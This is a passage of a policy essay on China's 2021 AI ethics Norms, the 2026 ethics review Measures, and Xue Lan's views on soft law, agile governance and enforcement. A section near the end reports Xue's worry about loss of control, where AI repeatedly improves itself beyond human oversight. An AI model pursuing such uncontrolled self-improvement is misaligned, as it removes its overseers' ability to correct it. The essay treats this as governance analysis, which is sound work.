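| Controllable and trustworthy AI | Robustness; users' ability to intervene; monitoring and emergency plans |
| Accountability | Logs that trace data, algorithms and models; staff qualifications |
| Ethical literacy | Not a criterion, though a separate chapter promotes ethics education |

The sixth subject in the Measures is transparency. Under Article 12 of the Norms, developers were to make AI transparent and "gradually" make it traceable. Reviewers now ask whether a project keeps logs that make it traceable, which they can check. The concern about algorithmic exploitation (算法压榨) is new. Geopolitechs connects it with platforms such as food delivery and ride-hailing, where algorithms manage workers.

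Other parts of the Norms became narrower in the required review. Article 3 allows humans to suspend an AI system at any time, while reviewers ask only whether users can control and intervene in its "basic operations". The Norms also make humans ultimately responsible for AI, but the Measures do not specify who is responsible when something goes wrong, though logs can help establish what happened.

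The criteria contain no numerical thresholds, such as a maximum difference in error rates between groups. Wei Yiming, who chairs an expert committee on science ethics for the industrial and IT sector, told Zhu that ethical principles need to become quantifiable technical indicators. Until they do, two committees could reach opposite decisions on the same system without either breaking the rules.

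The Measures do not cite the Norms. Article 1 names the law on scientific progress, the 2022 opinions and the 2023 measures as its bases, and refers generally to other rules. MIIT's explanation does not mention the Norms either.

The wording is still close. Article 3 of the Measures lists seven principles, and the first five match those of the 2023 measures. The other two, 保护隐私安全 (protect privacy and security) and 确保可控可信 (ensure controllability and trustworthiness), are identical to two headings in the Chinese text of the Norms, where they appear side by side in the same order. This match appeared only after the draft, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, which included controllability, accountability and intellectual property in its list, but not privacy. The drafters may have gone back to the Norms or used stock phrases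 from elsewhere, so the resemblance does not prove influence. Chongqing's guideline remains the clearer case, because its drafters said what they were drawing on.

### Duties that became law by other routes

Some duties in the Norms became binding through rules on particular kinds of AI, without any ethics review. Article 16 of the Norms asks suppliers for a simple way to turn off an AI mode. Since March 2022, according to Xie, Ren and Zhou, services that use recommendation algorithms must have an option in the interface to turn off personalised recommendation. They must also explain the basic logic of their recommendations, and may not use people's preferences or buying habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. The required option is narrower than the one in Article 16, because an app that stops personalising its videos can still use an algorithm to rank them by popularity.

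These rules took effect less than six months after the Norms came out. Regulators usually need longer to write and adopt rules, so work on the two texts probably overlapped.

Under Article 16, suppliers should also tell users that a product contains AI. China now has rules on labelling AI-generated content. In CCTV's *伦理协同规则 中国人工智能治理走在最前沿* (2026), the law professor Zhang Linghan called them the first of their kind in the world. A label on a picture can inform people who have never used the program that made it, whereas Article 16 covers only a product's users. But labels don't help someone whose loan application an algorithm has rejected, because there is no generated content to label.

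Regulators have also gone beyond the Norms, which do not mention emotional dependence on AI. Duan, Wang and colleagues describe rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, that address the risks of continuous emotional interaction with a machine.

### The hospital's system under the new rules

Suppose the vendor of the tumour-detection software begins work on a new version in late 2026. A system that can miss a tumour poses a risk to life and health, so the project falls under Article 2 and the vendor must have it reviewed. As well as reviewing its own work, the team now has to explain to a committee or service centre where the scans came from and how it tested the software. The reviewers will ask whether the choice of training data was reasonable. The developers no longer decide alone how much worse the software may perform on the county's older machines, although the reviewers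 still have no fixed limit to apply.

According to CCTV, developers presented Yijian 2.0 (一鉴), an AI system for ethics reviews with a focus on medical AI, in Shanghai in July 2026. The Measures encourage the use of such tools, but the committee or service centre still makes the decision.

The project probably does not need a second review by experts. The software marks suspicious areas for a radiologist to check, so it is hard to describe as "highly autonomous". If the vendor wanted the software to clear healthy patients without a doctor, the project would probably be on the high-risk list. The Measures do not define how autonomous a system must be to fall on that list.

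The hospital's own position changes less, because buying and using the software is not research or development. The pre-purchase assessment in Article 18 of the Norms is therefore still voluntary under the national rules. If the hospital retrains the software on its own scans, however, it becomes a developer and needs a review too. If it does so with the vendor, the two may recognise each other's review results. A hospital in Chongqing should be more careful, because the city's guideline lists the purchase and operation of AI among the activities that need review.

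Two gaps from the Norms remain. The vendor must now have an emergency plan, but the Measures do not require the compensation plan that Article 17 of the Norms recommends. Reviewers must also check whether the vendor discloses the software's purpose and risks, but the Measures do not specify to whom. The vendor could therefore comply by informing only the hospital, leaving the patient unaware that AI had read the scan.

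## What Xue Lan and colleagues say about putting the norms into practice

Xue Lan often speaks about AI governance but has said little in public about the Norms. Xue's clearest remarks on them date from their release in 2021. The 2020 remarks are about the 2019 Principles, and the 2026 interviews and speeches are about AI governance in general. Xue chairs the committee that issued the Norms, so all of these are a participant's views.

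### Company policies and the fear of a backlash

At the 2020 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Xue told Dou that more AI companies had published internal policies based on the 2019 Principles. Xue also thought that companies took too much data from users, and that they should collect less and better protect what they already had. Xue expected companies to benefit from doing so because users would accept their products more readily, but also saw a role for legislation.

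Dou did not name the companies. MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, published earlier in 2021, describes ethics codes at Baidu, Tencent and Megvii. Tencent issued its code in 2018, so it can't have based the code on principles from 2019. Megvii, whose Yin Qi sat on Xue's committee, went further than most and set up an ethics committee with a whistleblowing procedure, though one listed member said he had never joined. MERICS found that few companies had turned their commitments into concrete procedures. Xue was probably right that companies were writing policies, but there is little evidence that the policies changed their products.

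Xue gave the main argument for the Norms in an interview about their release on Schwarzman College's site. New technologies bring problems, he said, and if people ignore the small ones, these can build up until all of society opposes the technology and it can no longer develop. The Norms were meant to give companies a fairly clear standard and government departments a useful guide. Xue compared innovation and governance to two wheels that together drive AI forward.

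This gives the AI industry a reason to behave well even without penalties. The reason is weaker for any single company, which keeps all the profit from misusing data while the whole industry shares the damage to public trust. China had already seen such backlashes, including one that MERICS describes from August 2019, over privacy at the face-swapping video app ZAO. Regulators ordered ZAO's parent company to make changes, and the messaging app WeChat restricted some access to ZAO. A man also sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou for using facial recognition at its entrance, and won. Public anger mattered in these cases, which is consistent with Xue's argument, but it took a regulator or a court to make the companies respond.

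The image of two wheels also leaves out cases in which innovation and governance conflict. Xue didn't say which should take priority when the safest choice is not to release a product.

### Xue's complaints about soft law

In 2021, before the Norms came out, Xue and his frequent co-author Jia Kai published a paper on why governments had responded to AI with soft law. They complained of vague concepts, missing content and weak decision processes.

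*人工智能领域中软法治理的国际实践与中国思索* (2026), a Chinese article on soft law and AI, makes the usual practical case for soft law: it costs less to make than legislation, can respond flexibly to new technology, leaves companies room to develop, and draws more people into governance. Its main weakness is that it is usually unenforceable, so the article recommends combining it with binding law and adjusting the balance over time.

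Jia and Xue's complaints make a fair test of the Norms, since Xue's own committee issued them later that year.

The Norms are clearer than the Principles about who has to do what, but the committee did not define AI. A bank that scores loan applicants with a simple statistical formula can't tell from the text whether the Norms apply to it. Even if they did, the bank would not know how to check the formula for bias or fairness, because the committee did not define those terms either.

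The committee also added some missing content, such as emergency plans and limits on officials' power. But it did not rank the duties or explain what to do when two of them conflict. For example, a developer who wants a tumour detector to work equally well for elderly patients may need many more of their scans. Article 11 favours more complete data, while Article 3 protects the patients' privacy and right to consent.

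The decision process is the hardest to judge, because so little about the drafting is public that outsiders cannot tell whether it was better than the processes Jia and Xue had criticised. The Norms also contain no procedure for settling disputes over their meaning. If a customer and a company disagree about what counts as a "simple" way to switch off an AI mode, the customer has no formal way to get a ruling from the committee.

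### Problems, paths and roles

In 2022 Xue and Pang Zhenjing proposed a framework for the ethical governance of AI with three parts: identifying the ethical problems, choosing ways to deal with them, and assigning roles to those involved. The framework is general, not a guide to the Norms, but it helps show which part of this work the committee had done.

For the hospital's tumour detector, the problem might be that it misses more tumours on scans from older machines. Possible paths include advice to developers, an ethics review, and a legal limit on the error rate. The roles depend on the path. With a legal limit, for instance, the vendor would test the software, the regulator would check the results, and the hospital would report any later failures.

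The Norms are strongest on roles, because they divide duties among four groups. They name many problems, such as bias and leaks of personal data. They are weakest on the choice of path, since they rely on voluntary action for nearly everything, from photo filters to medical devices. The 2026 Measures add such a choice by setting simplified, ordinary and second reviews for different levels of risk.

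### The case for agile governance

Xue usually proposes agile governance as a way to deal with the slowness of law, and the committee included it in both the Principles and the Norms. Kuo asked Xue to explain the term in *Agile Governance*, an episode of the Sinica podcast recorded in Dalian in summer 2026.

Regulators normally study all the evidence, consult experts and others with an interest, and try to write rules without gaps. By the time they have finished, Xue said, AI has changed. New versions of the most advanced models can now appear within weeks, and AI affects almost every area of life. Regulators therefore have to act quickly and accept that their rules will be incomplete and sometimes inaccurate. Xue also wanted regulators and companies to stop treating each other as enemies. Kuo's outline of the episode lists light-touch tools as another element.

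A regulator worried about fake videos, for example, could require labels this year, see how people get round them, and change the rule next year, instead of waiting for a comprehensive AI law. Companies would help by explaining what their systems can detect. This seems better than spending five years on a law about technology that is obsolete by the time it passes.

The Norms themselves have not been very agile. The ministries did most of the adapting, through separate rules on particular kinds of AI.

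The main difficulty is that flexible rules without penalties may do little to change companies' behavior. A company that ignores the current version has no more reason to follow the next one, and frequent revision may even encourage it to put off complying. Cooperation is also risky, because officials who depend on companies to explain the technology may also depend on them to admit its problems.

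Jiang Xiaojuan (2025), a professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, sees incentives as the problem in *分布式AI治理*, a paper on "distributed" AI governance. Jiang argues that agreements on AI governance have been slow to take effect because centralised legal rules suit neither the technology nor the people meant to follow them. Jiang would rather have groups of companies adopt common rules, establish trust through technical means, and hold each other to the rules through reputation and competition. The state would still deal with serious harm. This could work where customers can compare products, since a hospital, for example, could refuse to buy from a vendor outside such a group. But job applicants can't choose which algorithm an employer uses.

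However, flexible rules can carry penalties. A ministry can write a short binding rule on one use of AI and amend it later, and companies have to comply in the meantime. The difficulty is therefore a stronger objection to relying on the Norms alone than to agile governance as a whole.

### What Xue's Tsinghua colleagues add

Xue's colleagues have also written more about AI governance in general than about the Norms. One exception is *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, a 2024 consultation draft on global AI governance from Xue's institute and the technology company Alibaba. Two Alibaba employees and two people from the institute wrote it, and Xiao Qian and Liang Zheng, a deputy dean of the institute, reviewed it.

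The draft presents the Norms as part of China's work on preventing risks and summarises their articles on transparency, data quality, bias and human control. It gives no example of a company changing a product because of them. Its most concrete example of ethics in practice comes from the standards for generative AI, which call for a test set of at least 4,000 questions and a pass rate of at least 95%. The draft says companies have largely put these standards into effect by filing their models with the authorities. It is easier to tell whether a developer has failed such a test than whether it has failed the Norms' duty to make AI "gradually" auditable.

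The draft urges patience with regulation, arguing that excitement about AI can lead officials to mistake possible risks for present ones and to regulate too much, too early. It calls a lack of development the greatest risk. Alibaba, which builds and sells AI models, would benefit from this advice. The draft also argues that only those who develop and apply the technology can directly perceive its risks. This overlooks the people on whom it is used, such as a patient whose tumour the software missed.

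Liang sounded more urgent in early 2025. According to the university's summary of a China Daily article, *中国正在塑造人工智能治理机制*, Liang argued that AI's abilities were growing exponentially, models were becoming more autonomous, and existing arrangements could not keep up. Liang wanted more adaptable arrangements, but was discussing global governance, not the Norms.

By July 2026 the discussion had moved on to whether other countries might adopt Chinese rules. Zhu Xufeng, dean of Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management, expected governments to study them and borrow selectively, according to China Economic Net's *Can China's AI governance experience travel?* (2026). Countries could also write rules together on problems no country can handle alone.

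At the same forum, a Huawei vice president argued for common global standards. In March the company had obtained an international certificate for its management of AI, after the Swiss firm SGS audited it. The certificate covered five business groups and nearly 100 sites. The Norms include no outside check of this kind. Still, a certificate for how a company manages AI does not show that any particular product is accurate or fair.

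### Severe risks and enforceable rules in 2026

In 2026 Xue spoke more about severe risks, which the 2019 Principles had already touched on. In 2024 Xue had co-authored "Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress", a paper in *Science*, with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Ethics and Governance* (January 2026), Xue's institute listed extreme risks first among its research areas. This work includes studying red lines, which are limits that AI systems or their developers should never cross.

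At the end of July, the state newspaper People's Daily published an interview with Xue, translated in Pekingnology's *Let's Talk It Through* (2026). Xue divided the risks into misuse, loss of control, and effects on society as a whole, and called loss of control the most concerning. Xue said humans must keep ultimate control and should never leave value judgements to AI. Xue was especially worried that AI might repeatedly improve itself without human engineers, so that nobody could know how capable it would become, and said that stage "must be avoided".

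This goes further than the Norms. Under Article 3, humans can suspend an AI system at any time, which assumes they will notice the danger and still be able to act. Xue now wanted to prevent a situation in which they might not. When the interviewer asked whether a pause in AI development could work, Xue described the danger of self-improvement but did not call for a pause.

In the interview, Xue praised China for introducing laws quickly when problems appear, but he also said that lawmaking tends to lag behind technology because it has to be rigorous and cautious. Both can be true if China is quick only by comparison with other countries. If lawmaking has to be cautious, agile governance can shorten the delay but not remove it.

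The other change was a greater emphasis on enforcement. In *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, a speech at Tsinghua published on 30 July, Xue (2026) compared AI with the early car. Cars became part of everyday life only with the help of better roads, driving licences, traffic laws and insurance. Xue said AI needs institutions too, including rules on liability, audits, certification, and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out products under supervision. These should turn values such as fairness and transparency into "measurable and enforceable technical requirements rather than slogans".

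One of Xue's examples was medical imaging. Reports suggested years ago that AI could read some images more accurately than doctors, but it is still hard to say who is ultimately responsible when lives are at stake. Article 3 of the Norms assigns that responsibility to humans without specifying which ones. In the speech, Xue treated liability as something institutions still have to settle, in effect admitting that a general statement is not enough.

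Xue made a similar argument about international governance in *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇*, an essay published on 8 October 2026. Xue wrote that industry self-regulation is flexible but lacks public accountability, and that countries need international rules they can check and enforce. Xue called the shortage of shared tests and standards a matter of survival now that frontier models such as Anthropic's Mythos can find cybersecurity flaws on a large scale by themselves. Xue suggested that countries recognise each other's safety evaluations, and that China and the United States begin by notifying each other about risks from frontier models.

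The essay is about relations between countries, and Xue did not apply its criticism to the Norms. Much of that criticism would apply to them, though, since they also rely on companies to regulate themselves. Xue has not rejected soft law and had already asked for legislation in 2020, so the speech and the essay seem to show a change of emphasis, towards checks that someone outside the company can carry out.

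### Outside views from Arcesati and MERICS

Rebecca Arcesati told Shen in 2021 that the Norms were more specific than earlier principles. Arcesati called the people behind China's approach "remarkably forward-looking" for thinking about long-term changes "from social alienation to existential risks", but also described a "heavy-handed model" in which the state tries to manage those changes.

That description fits Chinese AI policy better than it fits the Norms, which have no penalties and do not mention existential risks. It also differs from Xue's account of light-touch tools and cooperation with companies. Both accounts are partly true, since officials may consult a company closely about a new rule and still be able to order its app off the market.

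Arcesati also wrote the MERICS report, so these outside assessments come from a single analyst. The report predates the Norms, so it can't show whether they worked, but it explains why voluntary norms might fail. AI companies have commercial reasons to avoid costly safeguards. Many also sell to the police and other security agencies, which means the government that asks them to be ethical is also an important customer for surveillance. MERICS names Megvii, which had a seat on the committee, among the companies associated with software for tracking ethnic minorities.

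This is a serious problem for the idea of two wheels. Xue's argument assumes that companies and government both lose if the public turns against AI. A company that sells surveillance software to the police may lose very little, because the people the software is used on are not its customers and may have no safe way to object. Article 7 of the Norms limits officials' use of power, but nobody outside the government can enforce it.

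Some of the report's other criticisms apply less now. In 2021 MERICS found that most developers of medical AI were technology companies not covered by existing ethics committees, and that some committees lacked AI experts. The 2026 Measures cover technology companies and require AI experts on every committee. MERICS also questioned how much scholars could influence the government and companies, and the resemblance between the Norms and the Measures does not show how much influence they had.

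Xue and colleagues do not appear to have replied to Arcesati or MERICS. In the People's Daily interview, which did not cover surveillance, Xue did defend the state's leading role, saying that no other country guides AI as actively as China and that society cannot let AI companies decide where it is going.
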